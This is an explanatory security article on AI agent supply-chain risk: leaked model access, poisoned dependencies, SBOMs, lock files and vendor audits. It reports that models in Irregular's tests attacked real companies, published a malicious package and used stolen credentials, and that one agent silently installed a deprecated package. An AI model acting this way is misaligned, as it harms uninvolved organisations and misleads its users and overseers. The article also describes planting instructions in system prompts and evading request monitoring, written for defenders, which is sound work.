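On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. The company gave a dozen launch partners and about 40 other organisations access for defensive work. Tech Brew (2026) reports that members of a private Discord group that looks for unreleased AI models told Bloomberg they gained access the same day. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that they still had access when Bloomberg published the story two weeks later.

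SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) relays reports that the group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group reportedly worked out where the model was partly from details of the breach at Mercor, the training-data company affected by the LiteLLM attack.

The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* places more emphasis on the group's guess at the model's web address, but an address alone shouldn't be enough to use a restricted model. If the reports are right, the contractor's credentials already worked for Mythos Preview, and the group lacked only the address. Bloomberg's source also said the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models, which would be consistent with credentials covering much more than one evaluation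 job.

The evidence that the group had access is stronger than the evidence of how it got in. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, but the account of its route seems to rest mainly on one unnamed person and some documents. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment, and said it had no sign that the activity went beyond that vendor.

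Misuse of this kind is hard to spot because the login is valid. The group also reportedly avoided hacking tasks so that nobody would notice it, which means monitoring for dangerous requests might not have helped.

David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. If 2,000 people had access and each had only a one in 1,000 chance of sharing it, there would be about an 86% chance that at least one would. But the person in this case reportedly worked for an evaluator, so a shorter list of partners would not have prevented the leak.

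### Client reports stolen from Red Hat

The software company Red Hat has a consulting arm that builds systems for clients. In September 2025, attackers calling themselves the Crimson Collective copied data from a GitLab server the consultants used. According to Red Hat's *Security update* (2025), the server's contents included project specifications, example code, internal messages and limited business contact details.

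FINRA describes a much more serious loss of about 570 gigabytes from over 28,000 repositories, including around 800 client reports containing details of networks, settings and authentication tokens. These figures match the attackers' claims, so they aren't independent confirmation.

Red Hat initially said that the server didn't typically hold sensitive personal data and that it had found none so far, CyberScoop reported. That may have been true of most of the server, but Red Hat had been developing a customer management system for Nissan's dealerships, and the theft exposed the data of 21,000 customers of one dealership company in Japan. Red Hat discovered the intrusion on September 26 and notified Nissan on October 3, according to *Third-Party Breach at Red Hat Leaks Data of 21,000 Nissan Customers* (Willing, 2025).

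The attackers claimed that they had already used stolen tokens to enter clients' systems. Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *Hackers (The Crimson Collective) use leaked authentication tokens to access customer systems* (2025) reports this claim without confirming it, although the title states it as fact. The agency told organisations to replace every credential they had shared with Red Hat, and to ask whether their own IT providers had used Red Hat's consultants. Replacing every credential is difficult for a client that kept no record of what it shared.

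None of this involved an AI agent, as far as anyone has reported. There also seems to be no published case of an attacker using an integrator's leftover credentials against a deployed agent. The closest is probably the old testing credential in the Klue breach, but Klue was the connector's vendor, not an outside integrator. The lack of cases is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because company agents are fairly new and a victim that announces "compromised credentials" may never explain who created them.

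### The test environment at Irregular

Irregular tests AI models for several leading developers. In one type of test, called capture the flag, a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic ran its models in these tests without the usual safeguards against hacking, to measure what the models could do. It also told them in its prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access.

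In fact the machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic discovered this in July 2026, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what Claude did to three real organisations:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.
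- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI. Fifteen real systems ran the package in the hour or so that it was available. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

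In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. OpenAI's and Meta's models also attacked real companies during Irregular's tests, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. One evaluator's test environment therefore led to incidents involving models from three competing developers.

Anthropic attributes the open connection to both a "misconfiguration" and a "misunderstanding". Whoever runs the machines can correct a misconfiguration, but two firms can misunderstand each other even if each has set up its own part as it meant to. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* calls the internet access unintentional, but also argues that realistic tests sometimes need it. Irregular plans to document each test's setup and assumptions with its customers. An evaluator may have good reason to allow internet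 access, and a developer to tell a model that it has none, but the combination is dangerous and neither firm could see it by checking only its own part.

It is still unclear who should have noticed. Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic whether anyone at either firm was responsible for reviewing the network logs, and complained in September that Anthropic had not answered (Casar, 2026).

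Another weakness in Irregular's account is that it traces the problem to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different one. In a related criticism, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that a shared cause doesn't turn several incidents into one. Irregular has not published a total number of incidents.

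The organisations that Claude attacked were in the worst position. They had no contract with Irregular or Anthropic, and the two that Anthropic had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed the intrusions. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that the party that caused the harm held the main evidence and looked at it only after an unrelated event. Occasional checks would probably not have been enough. Six of the 141,006 runs were bad, so someone who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had roughly a 4% chance of seeing one of them.

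Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. Its later alignment assessment moves away from that view, concluding that the models were reckless and tended to interpret evidence in ways that let them continue. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

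Both explanations seem right. Anthropic still believes that isolating the machines would have prevented all four incidents. But an ordinary test script on an open network would have contacted only the addresses its author gave it. Irregular had given the models the internal addresses of their targets, and a few searched elsewhere anyway. A misunderstanding about who has closed a network is therefore more dangerous when the software under test is an agent.

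In August, Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside evaluators to verify that the environment is isolated before every evaluation and to monitor runs as they happen. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment. An instruction still applies if someone has left the connection open.

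### What an integrator can change in an agent

A consultant on an ordinary database project can do serious damage by copying records, creating a hidden account or switching off the audit log. An agent's integrator can often do the same, because the agent needs access to such databases. The integrator can also change how the agent decides what to do.

| | Database project | Agent deployment |
|---|---|---|
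| Instructions | Code that does the same thing each time | A prompt that affects every task |
| Tools | A connection used as its code specifies | A tool the model may use in tasks nobody planned |
| Logging | Who read or changed which record | Also what the agent had read before it acted |

The system prompt is the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. In the contract example, an integrator could add a line to it that makes the agent send a copy of every contract to an outside mailbox. Defences against prompt injection would probably miss this line, because they mainly look for instructions in emails, documents and tool results, and the system prompt is where legitimate instructions are supposed to be. A model might refuse an obviously criminal instruction, but a request for an extra copy could easily pass as company policy.

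The security company CodeWall reported that outsiders could have rewritten the system prompts of Lilli, an AI platform that the consultancy McKinsey built for its own staff. *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* describes how, on February 28, 2026, CodeWall's automated hacking agent found 22 entry points that didn't require a login. One had a SQL injection flaw, which lets an attacker slip database commands into ordinary input. Within two hours the agent could read from and write to the live database, which also stored the prompts.

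CodeWall counted 46.5 million chat messages in the database, some about client work, so a client's business could have been exposed even if the client had never heard of Lilli. CodeWall told McKinsey on March 1, and McKinsey closed the unprotected entry points the next day. McKinsey (2026) replied that an investigation with an outside forensics firm had found no evidence that the researcher or anyone else without authorisation had accessed client data. Both accounts can be true, because CodeWall counted what it could have reached and says it looked at no more than it needed to.

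CodeWall sells this type of testing, and some of its claims deserve caution. D'Angelo, in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, notes that CodeWall didn't publish the exact inputs it used, which limits what outsiders can confirm. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* mentions 95 writable system prompts, but CodeWall itself reports 95 model configurations and doesn't say it changed any of them. CodeWall also says that a modified prompt leaves no trace in the logs, which is too strong because a database can record every change if that logging is switched on.

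D'Angelo and others are right that the flaw was ordinary. CodeWall had no account or job at McKinsey and needed the flaw to reach the prompts, so Lilli is not an example of integrator access. It is still relevant because an integrator often has the same write access legitimately and may only need to log in to change the prompts.

An integrator who sets up an agent's tools can attach a new connector, request wider permissions or turn off approval prompts. A database consultant can add connections too, but each one does only what its code specifies, whereas a model can combine a new tool with all the others it already has.

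The integrator who sets up an agent often decides how many records of its sessions to keep. If the agent sends a contract to the wrong person, the mail system's log shows a normal-looking message from the agent's account. To find out why the agent sent it, an investigator needs the system prompt, the text the agent had read and the tool calls it made. Keeping everything is also risky, because the attacker in the Cursor case found working credentials in old agent sessions.

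Harmful changes to a prompt can also be hard to find by testing. Altered database code usually causes the same harm whenever it runs under the same conditions, but a line in a prompt may matter only for certain requests. If it affects one request in 200, a tester who tries 50 typical requests has about a 22% chance of seeing the effect. Comparing the prompt with an approved copy is much easier, as it is with a connector's tool descriptions, but the company has to keep that copy where the integrator can't change it.

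## Software bills of materials and version pinning

To compare a connector or a prompt with an approved copy, a company needs a record of what it approved. For ordinary programs, many software firms already keep a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a program's components. The list is nested because most programs consist largely of packages that other people wrote, and those packages contain further packages.

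*2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the American cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with 17 partner organisations, sets out what an SBOM should record. For each component, an SBOM should list the name, producer, version, licence, at least one identifier and a hash. A hash is a digital fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file. The SBOM should also show which components depend on which. Its author should mark any information they don't know, and distinguish it from information they are withholding.

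The two main formats are SPDX, which began as a way to track software licences, and CycloneDX, which came from the software security non-profit OWASP. CycloneDX added entries for machine-learning models in 2023, with details such as training data and measured performance, and SPDX added profiles for AI models and datasets in 2024. These additions mostly describe the model, not the connectors attached to it. CycloneDX can also list outside services and their addresses, which comes closer to describing a connector.

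In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of fields for the SBOMs of AI systems. One field describes how data moves through the system, including the outside services it calls. An SBOM with this field could record that an agent sends mail through another company's connector.

### Origins and current law

SBOMs became government policy after the SolarWinds compromise. In 2020, investigators found that attackers had put malicious code into updates of Orion, a SolarWinds program for managing networks, and that about 18,000 customers had received it. The United States responded with Executive Order 14028 on May 12, 2021 (Application Security Standards, *SBOM Executive Order*). The Commerce Department published the first minimum elements for an SBOM two months later.

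An SBOM would not have stopped the SolarWinds attack. The attackers added their code while SolarWinds was building its own product, Orion, and SolarWinds then signed and shipped the result. Even an accurate SBOM would still have listed Orion under its correct name and version.

CISA's 2026 list replaces the one from 2021 and expands what an SBOM should cover from top-level dependencies to the whole dependency tree. The new list creates no new requirements, so an American company that wants an SBOM from a connector vendor will usually have to ask for it, preferably before signing a contract.

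From December 2027, the EU Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers of "products with digital elements", which include most commercial hardware and software, to draw up an SBOM as part of their technical documentation. The Act's reporting duties began on September 11, 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026), a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an actively exploited flaw or a severe incident, and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for an exploited flaw, or within a month for a severe incident.

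The Act will give connector customers only limited help. Manufacturers don't have to show customers the SBOM, and it has to cover only top-level dependencies, so it can omit a library like LiteLLM, which is often an indirect dependency. The Act also largely excludes pure cloud services and non-commercial open-source projects, so many remote connectors and hobbyists' MCP servers may fall outside it.

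### Using an SBOM after someone finds a flaw

An SBOM is most useful when someone announces that a widely used package is dangerous:

1. The package's maintainers publish an advisory that names the affected versions.
2. The company searches its SBOMs for those versions and gets a list of the connectors that contain them.
3. It checks whether the flaw matters in each connector. Some vendors publish a machine-readable statement about this, in a format called VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange).
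4. It updates the affected connectors or switches them off. If the package was malicious, it also replaces every credential the package could have read.

Without SBOMs, a company with 30 connectors would have to inspect each one or ask its vendor to find out whether it contained a compromised library. That would have been slow after the March attack on LiteLLM, which many people had installed as a dependency of other software.

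CISA wants SBOMs to be complete enough that if a search doesn't find the package, the company can conclude it is unaffected. This conclusion is only safe if the SBOM matches the software that is actually running.

Checking version numbers can also miss unsafe settings. Some applications need a settings change as well as the fixed version of the MCP Python SDK, but an SBOM would list the fixed version even if the developer had never made that change.

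### Pinning a package and locking its dependencies

A company that pins a component to one version hasn't necessarily fixed the packages underneath.

Suppose version 2.1 of a connector requires version 40 or later of an encryption library. A company that pins the connector will always get version 2.1, but whenever the installer builds the connector from scratch, it may fetch the newest version of the library that meets the requirement. To prevent this, the company needs a lock file, which lists the exact version of every package in the dependency tree. If the lock file also contains hashes, the installer can reject any package that differs from the one the company approved.

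*Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) reports that James Lagermann, of the network security company Corelight, found this problem in the company's own lab. An administrator's workstation ran an MCP server pinned to a single release. Over five weeks, with no change to its configuration, the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the encryption library and the MCP SDK. The project had a lock file with hashes, but the launcher, uvx, which downloads and runs Python packages in one step, did not use it.

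The workstation would have been a good target. In one week, its MCP servers connected over 1,600 times to 11 systems that administrators use to run the network, including the firewall.

The launcher usually reused a stored copy of the server and rebuilt it about once every two days. PyPI quarantined the malicious LiteLLM versions in March after about 40 minutes. A machine that rebuilds every 48 hours has roughly a 1.4% chance of rebuilding in any given 40 minutes. If a company had 100 such machines, all running connectors that depended on LiteLLM and rebuilding at independent times, there would be about a 75% chance that at least one installed a malicious version.

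Corelight also reviewed 35 MCP servers from two vendor catalogues and its lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation would fetch dependencies from a public registry at every launch, or at every new install or image build. The sample is small and not random, so two-thirds is a poor estimate for connectors in general, but the problem extends beyond one badly packaged server.

Corelight locked the whole dependency tree for five servers by installing them from lock files with hashes, and it turned off update checks. Over the next two weeks the servers started 457 times, and the installed packages matched the original list every time.

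However, a locked connector keeps its old flaws. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages, including some that mattered for security, were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day. Lagermann checks the servers for known flaws every night and updates any affected ones the next morning.

A company that can't manage this could instead wait three days before adopting any new release, with an exception for urgent security fixes. Registries or developers removed the malicious versions of LiteLLM and Nx Console within hours, so this delay would have avoided them. Waiting wouldn't help against an attacker who stays hidden for months, as SolarWinds' attackers did.

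Catalogues can do some of this work for their users. Docker pins each server in its MCP catalogue to an exact snapshot of its source code and reviews every change of snapshot. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex look for risky changes, and a person makes the final decision. Docker acknowledges that agents that read untrusted code can't be fully trusted, since the code could contain a prompt injection.

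Signing establishes who made a component, whereas pinning and locking only keep it the same. The publisher uses a private key to produce a signature for a file, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If Anthropic had signed the Claude Code extension and Cursor's editor had checked the signature, the editor would have rejected the tampered copy. Signing would have helped much less against LiteLLM's October attacker, who went through the company's own release process, because a signature from that process would have been genuine, as SolarWinds' was.

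### Abandoned servers that agents remember

These controls don't help if a company pins a connector that was unsafe from the start. Coding agents sometimes pick abandoned MCP servers from memory, a pattern that security researchers at Glow Labs call MCPhantom.

Glow Labs reviewed transcripts of real coding sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested a deprecated server, one its developers no longer recommend. Zorz reports that in 98% of these sessions the agent appears to have supplied the name from the model's training data, and in the other 2% the user had asked for the old package by name. These percentages don't measure how often agents install or suggest deprecated servers, because Glow Labs looked only at sessions where this had already happened. The pattern appeared with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, so it probably isn't specific to one model.

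In one example, an agent needed an MCP server for GitHub. GitHub maintains its own, but the agent picked an old Anthropic reference server from an archived repository. Glow Labs found four serious flaws in those reference servers. The worst was in the Puppeteer server, which lets an agent control a browser. It would allow a prompt injection to run any command on the user's machine. The maintainers archived the server in May 2025 and don't plan to fix the flaw. Nobody has seen an attacker use it, but npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, has recorded more than 17.3 million downloads of the deprecated packages since July 2025.

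An SBOM would probably miss these servers. Tools often build an SBOM from a project's dependency file, but an agent can start a server through a launcher without adding it to that file. Even if someone listed them by hand, a search for known flaws could find nothing, because these four have no CVE numbers, the identifiers that most vulnerability databases use.

A company has to look for connectors on developers' machines, particularly in the settings files where agents list them. It also shouldn't rely on the agent to check packages. In one session, an agent looked up a package, learned that it was deprecated, installed it anyway and didn't tell the user.

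### Are SBOMs "structurally incomplete" for agents?

Chu (2026) argues in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that SBOMs, package signing and vulnerability databases are "structurally incomplete" for agents. An agent's behaviour depends partly on things these controls weren't designed to cover, such as model weights, prompts, stored memories and MCP servers that can send the agent new instructions while it is running.

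Agents load much of what matters at run time. Corelight's server is a clear example, but it doesn't show that the problem is structural, because the parts that changed were ordinary Python packages and a lock file solved it. A remote connector's tool list is a harder case, because the customer can record it but can't lock it.

Some important parts of an agent are text, such as system prompts, skills and tool descriptions. A company can hash these as easily as code. CISA allows an SBOM to omit files that aren't code, but also to include those that matter for security, such as configuration files. A hash would show that a description had changed, but not whether the new wording was harmful. Vulnerability databases offer little help with that because they mostly match packages and versions. An inventory also can't list in advance the text an agent will receive while running, such as the contents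 of emails.

Chu's argument is strongest for remote connectors, whose customers can't see the components. A vendor could share an SBOM, and CISA intends its minimum elements to cover cloud software too. But CISA warns that cloud services change so often that a new SBOM for every change could overwhelm the vendor and the customer. The customer would also have no easy way to check that the SBOM matched the software on the vendor's servers.

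In the Postmark incident, a new version of an npm connector for the email service Postmark began sending an attacker a hidden copy of each outgoing message. A company that had locked an earlier version would not have received the malicious line of code, and an SBOM would have helped other companies find the affected machines. Neither control would have spotted the line itself, but comparing the two versions could have. Chu therefore goes too far in claiming that such attacks are "structurally undetectable" without a new kind of inventory.

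Chu proposes an "agent bill of materials" that would add the missing parts, including a hash of the system prompt, each tool's permissions and the date of its last security review. Customers can't hash the weights of a closed model, so the model's vendor would issue a certificate tying the model's name to a particular version. The proposal is not an agreed standard, and the certificate would be only as reliable as the vendor. Still, most of the fields would be useful even if companies kept them in a spreadsheet.

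### Four incidents compared

| Incident | Effect of an SBOM | More useful control |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen token | None | A list of grants, with scopes and owners |
| Poisoned dependency | Faster response | A lock file with hashes |
| Drifting remote connector | None | A stored hash of the tool list |
| Contractor's login | None | A list of outsiders' accounts, with end dates |

Drift's customers had no faulty component to find, because the attacker took tokens from the vendor's systems. They needed a list of everything they had allowed Drift to access. For Vercel, a similar list would have had to come from its Google settings, not its purchasing records.

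In a case like the LiteLLM poisoning, a software bill of materials (SBOM) would have helped a company find affected machines faster, but it wouldn't have prevented the installation. A lock file would have prevented it, unless the company updated the file during the few hours when the malicious version was available.

Dropbox's connector tripled its number of tools, but this may not have changed any component a customer could see or pin. An SBOM is even less help when a contractor still has a working login, because there may be nothing wrong with the software.

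An SBOM would have helped with only one incident in four, but its value to a company depends on how often that company faces each of the four types. A company whose developers run dozens of local connectors will face poisoned packages much more often than an office that uses three remote ones. SBOMs are worth having for local connectors. For remote connectors, a company would do better to spend the time on a different kind of record.

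### A sample inventory record

The record below is for the mail connector in the contract example, with an invented vendor called MailBridge.

| Field | Entry | Among CISA's minimum elements? |
|---|---|---|
| Name and producer | Mail connector, MailBridge | Yes |
| Version | Unknown; the vendor doesn't publish one | Yes |
| Components | Withheld by the vendor | Yes |
| Owner | Head of sales operations | No |
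| Endpoint | The exact server address approved at the last review | No |
| Scopes | Read mail, send mail | No |
| Hash of the tool descriptions | 9f2c…e741, covering two tools | No |
| Downstream AI services | One, which summarises long email threads | No |
| Date of last review | November 16, 2026 | No |
| How to revoke access | Remove the grant in the mail provider's administrator settings | No |

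The first three fields, which an SBOM would normally supply, contain almost nothing useful here. The other seven would help in several of the incidents already described. If MailBridge announced a breach, the scopes would show what the attacker could reach, and the last field would keep someone from disconnecting the agent while leaving the mailbox token active. The owner decides whether the sales team can do without the connector for a day.

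A daily script could check some of the entries. It would fetch the tool list, sort it, and hash the tools' names, descriptions and input specifications together. If MailBridge added "create forwarding rule", the hash would change and the script would alert the owner. The script should always use the same test account, because some connectors show different tools to different users, which could look like drift. It can also compare the endpoint and scopes with the approved ones.

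The downstream AI services are much harder to verify. The company can ask MailBridge which AI services receive its mail, but it can't see what happens on MailBridge's servers. This entry therefore depends on MailBridge's answer and on whether MailBridge has to report changes.

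## Vendor risk assessment and contracts

Companies usually get such answers through vendor risk assessment, which means checking a supplier's security before signing a contract and while it runs. For a connector like MailBridge's, the process has six steps:

1. The company lists its suppliers, usually from purchasing records.
2. It ranks them by how much they can access. MailBridge may cost $20,000 a year and the office landlord $2 million, but only MailBridge holds mailbox tokens.
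3. It sends the riskiest suppliers a questionnaire. Standard forms can run to hundreds of questions on matters such as encryption and former employees' accounts.
4. It asks for an outside auditor's report, because the questionnaire contains only the vendor's own answers.
5. It negotiates contract terms.
6. It repeats the review, typically once a year.

A yearly review is too slow for many connectors. The number of tools in Dropbox's connector tripled in six weeks, and a company that reviewed it yearly could have missed the new tools for more than ten months.

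A vendor can honestly answer yes to a broad question like "Do you protect your credentials?" and still have a serious gap. According to TechInformed, LiteLLM said its March compromise was worse because its build jobs shared one environment, its release credentials were long-lived keys stored as settings, and it had not pinned the security scanner that attackers poisoned. A customer who asked where the release keys were stored and how long they lasted might have learned about that weakness.

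### What a SOC 2 report attests

SOC 2 is the audit report that American companies most often request from software vendors. An accounting firm examines the vendor's controls under standards set by the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. The report always covers security and can also cover availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report gives an opinion on whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often three to twelve months.

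Suppose MailBridge requires a manager to approve every software release. It made 400 releases during the audit period, and the auditor checks 25 of them. If four releases skipped approval, the sample has about a 77% chance of missing all four. The auditor would then correctly report no exceptions, even though an attacker needs only one unapproved release.

A SOC 2 auditor doesn't promise that the vendor's software has no flaws, that an agent using it will resist prompt injection, or that the controls will still work next month. The vendor also decides which system the report describes, and can leave out controls that its own suppliers run. MailBridge's report could omit the AI service that summarises its customers' mail. A buyer has to read the system description and the exceptions to find out, and many probably look only for the SOC 2 badge.

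Auditors are starting to offer assurance that is closer to what buyers of agents need. In October 2026 the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company announced a certification for AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks, but it is too new to have a track record.

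### Contract terms and the main frameworks

A contract can require the vendor to do things that a questionnaire only asks about. For MailBridge, the useful terms would be roughly these:

| Term | What the customer would want |
|---|---|
| Breach notice | Word within a fixed number of hours if MailBridge suspects that someone reached its tokens |
| Subprocessors | A list of every company that handles the mail, including AI services, with notice before it changes |
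| Audit rights | Access to logs and test results, especially after an incident |
| Return of access | Deletion of tokens and copied mail when the contract ends |
| Connector changes | Notice before MailBridge adds tools or scopes |

The customer should still revoke the grant when the contract ends, because it can't see whether MailBridge deleted the tokens. With an integrator, "return of access" must also cover accounts, service credentials and client material. Small customers will often have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

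The main American guide to supplier risk is Special Publication 800-161 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It tells organisations to manage this risk at three levels: the whole enterprise, each line of business and each system. NIST wrote it mainly for federal agencies, and private companies can use it voluntarily.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. These firms must keep a register of their contracts for technology services and include certain terms in those contracts. They remain responsible to their regulators even when a vendor caused the problem. They must also send a first report of a major incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, so they have a strong reason to demand fast notice from vendors.

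Neither framework is specifically about agents, and newer guidance on agents tends to cover suppliers in less detail. OWASP's 2026 list of the top ten risks for agentic applications, published in December 2025, includes supply-chain weaknesses. In January 2026, NIST asked the public for advice on securing AI agents. In the meantime, a company can apply the older frameworks to connectors, but it has to write its own questions about tools, scopes and tokens.

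### Unsanctioned connections

All six steps work only if the company knows it has a supplier. They probably would not have covered Context.ai, which a Vercel employee had signed up for independently.

Assessing Context.ai might not have helped either. The *Security Incident Response Statement* describes the breached office suite as a consumer product, separate from the one Context.ai sold to businesses, which ran in customers' own environments. A careful assessor who asked about the business product could have received truthful, reassuring answers that did not apply to the breached suite.

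Employees can connect agents to work systems in several ways without asking anyone. The Hacker News' *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026) describes the main ones:

- The employee clicks "Allow" on an OAuth consent screen.
- The employee links an account to an assistant that works by text message.
- The agent signs in with the employee's saved password.
- The employee creates a long-lived key and gives it to the agent.
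- The agent runs on the employee's laptop and reads whatever the laptop can reach.

An agent's connections to company accounts may not appear in purchasing records. An administrator can find OAuth grants in the company's Google or Microsoft settings and can require approval for new ones. An agent that uses a saved password is much harder to spot because its logins look like the employee's. A ban could push people from OAuth grants to saved passwords, so a quick way to get an agent approved is probably more useful than a stricter questionnaire.

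DORA's register has the same gap. It starts from contracts that the firm knows about, so a free tool that one analyst connected won't be in the register unless someone looks for it.

### Fourth parties and the Zoom example

Even a carefully chosen supplier may pass data to others. PromptArmor assessed how likely each of the 7,517 tools in 487 Claude connectors was to send requests to a second AI service. It flagged 386 tools (about 5%) and the 189 connectors (39%) that contained at least one of them.

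These counts are judgements about what the tools probably do, not measurements of where data went. Of the tools counted, 109 generate text, images or other media, and almost certainly use a model. Another 122 do semantic search or make recommendations, which a vendor could plausibly run on its own models without involving another company. The count could also be too low, since a tool may call an AI service without its description mentioning it.

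PromptArmor's Zoom example shows how the data could travel:

1. An employee asks Claude to find the meeting where colleagues agreed the lowest price they would accept from a client.
2. Claude calls the Zoom connector's "Search Meetings" tool, and puts the client's name and the subject in the query.
3. Zoom's AI may send the query to any of its 12 AI subprocessors, and can use ten different families of models to produce an answer.
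4. Zoom returns the answer to Claude, which passes it on to the employee.

A company may have reviewed Anthropic and Zoom, but up to 12 subprocessors could also handle a query that Claude sends through the Zoom connector. Some of this risk isn't new, because Zoom already holds the company's recordings, and the company may have accepted the same subprocessors when it turned on Zoom's own AI features. But the connector also exposes whatever Claude puts in the query. If Claude had just read a contract through another connector, the query could include a price that nobody mentioned on Zoom.

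A contract helps more than an assessment here. No customer will send questionnaires to 12 companies it has no dealings with, but it can make Zoom contractually responsible for them. EU data protection law already requires vendors to pass on their obligations to subprocessors that handle personal data. In this case, the customer can also avoid the issue by not using the flagged tool, since PromptArmor flagged only one of Zoom's five. That would be less practical for the 54 connectors in which it flagged at least half of the tools.

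### Delve and LiteLLM's certifications

A buyer who relies on an audit report also relies on whoever prepared it. Delve is a startup whose software helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar audits. In March 2026 DeepDelver, an anonymous writer who claimed to work for one of Delve's customers, accused the startup of faking the process (*Delve*, 2026). The post alleged that Delve supplied minutes of board meetings that never happened and wrote auditors' conclusions, which cooperative audit firms then signed. Auditors are supposed to form their own conclusions because a company that sets up the controls has an interest in finding that they work.

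IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) highlights an especially serious allegation that audit conclusions were produced before the observation period had ended. If that is true, those reports were worthless as Type 2 reports, because nobody can know whether a control worked throughout a period that has not ended.

Delve denies it. Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* says that licensed, independent auditors, not Delve, test the controls and issue the audit reports. It says the minutes and policies were templates that customers were supposed to edit. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, chief executive Kaushik later apologised for falling short of Delve's own standards, promised to remove audit firms that didn't meet those standards, and offered free re-audits. Kaushik also wrote that the evidence came from an attacker who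 bought the product under false pretences and stole company data.

A theft might reveal the writer's motives but wouldn't make the documents false. The offer of re-audits doesn't prove fraud either, though removing auditors is hard to reconcile with the first reply's confidence in them. The most believable part of the post may be DeepDelver's admission that their company adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them. If other customers did the same, their documents were misleading whether or not Delve intended it.

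The dispute also affected those customers' own customers. In *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026), Scape assured readers that its controls existed independently of Delve. That may well be true, but audits are meant to spare buyers from having to take the vendor's word for it.

Digital Today reports that LiteLLM had hired Delve for two certifications. There is no evidence that the certifications contributed to the compromise, although attackers published the malicious LiteLLM packages less than a week after DeepDelver's post. A company with flawless audits could have used the same compromised scanner.

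Later events at LiteLLM are a better test of SOC 2. The company switched to Vanta, a competitor of Delve, and by early September it had posted a new report validated by an independent auditor (*Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*). On October 21, LiteLLM's own release system "built, signed and published" another malicious version.

The auditor may have done nothing wrong. A thorough audit might have found one cause of the attack, a key that had leaked in May and still worked. The other cause was an approval rule that LiteLLM relaxed in the week of the attack, after the report had come out, so a customer who read the report in September could not have known about the change.

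### The Cathedral intrusion

Anthropic has far more money and security staff than most companies that buy connectors. Even so, the security startup Cathedral reported in October 2026 that its AI agents had gotten into some of Anthropic's business systems through other companies' software in under 12 hours. Yildirim (2026), in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, relays The Washington Post's account of Cathedral's draft report, in which the agents found paths to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages.

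Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a "limited set" of its sales, human resources and IT systems. These held business contact details for customers and partners, and some basic user account records. Anthropic said the researchers had not reached source code, model weights or users' conversations with Claude.

Anthropic's bug-bounty programme pays outside researchers to report flaws. The company accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done, and said Cathedral had overstated the risk. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*.

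Cathedral and Anthropic each have a reason to slant their accounts. Cathedral sells AI-driven security, and one of its founders was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, while Anthropic has customers to reassure. But their descriptions of the damage are compatible. Salaries and internal messages are sensitive, but losing them is much less serious than losing the model weights. The argument about the rules is harder to settle without the full record of what Cathedral did and when it told Anthropic.

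According to Anthropic, the researchers had spent several days before the intrusion trying to breach its software directly, and failed. The route through third-party software took them less than a day. This was a single attempt by one team, but it is a stronger argument for worrying about suppliers than Cathedral's own report.

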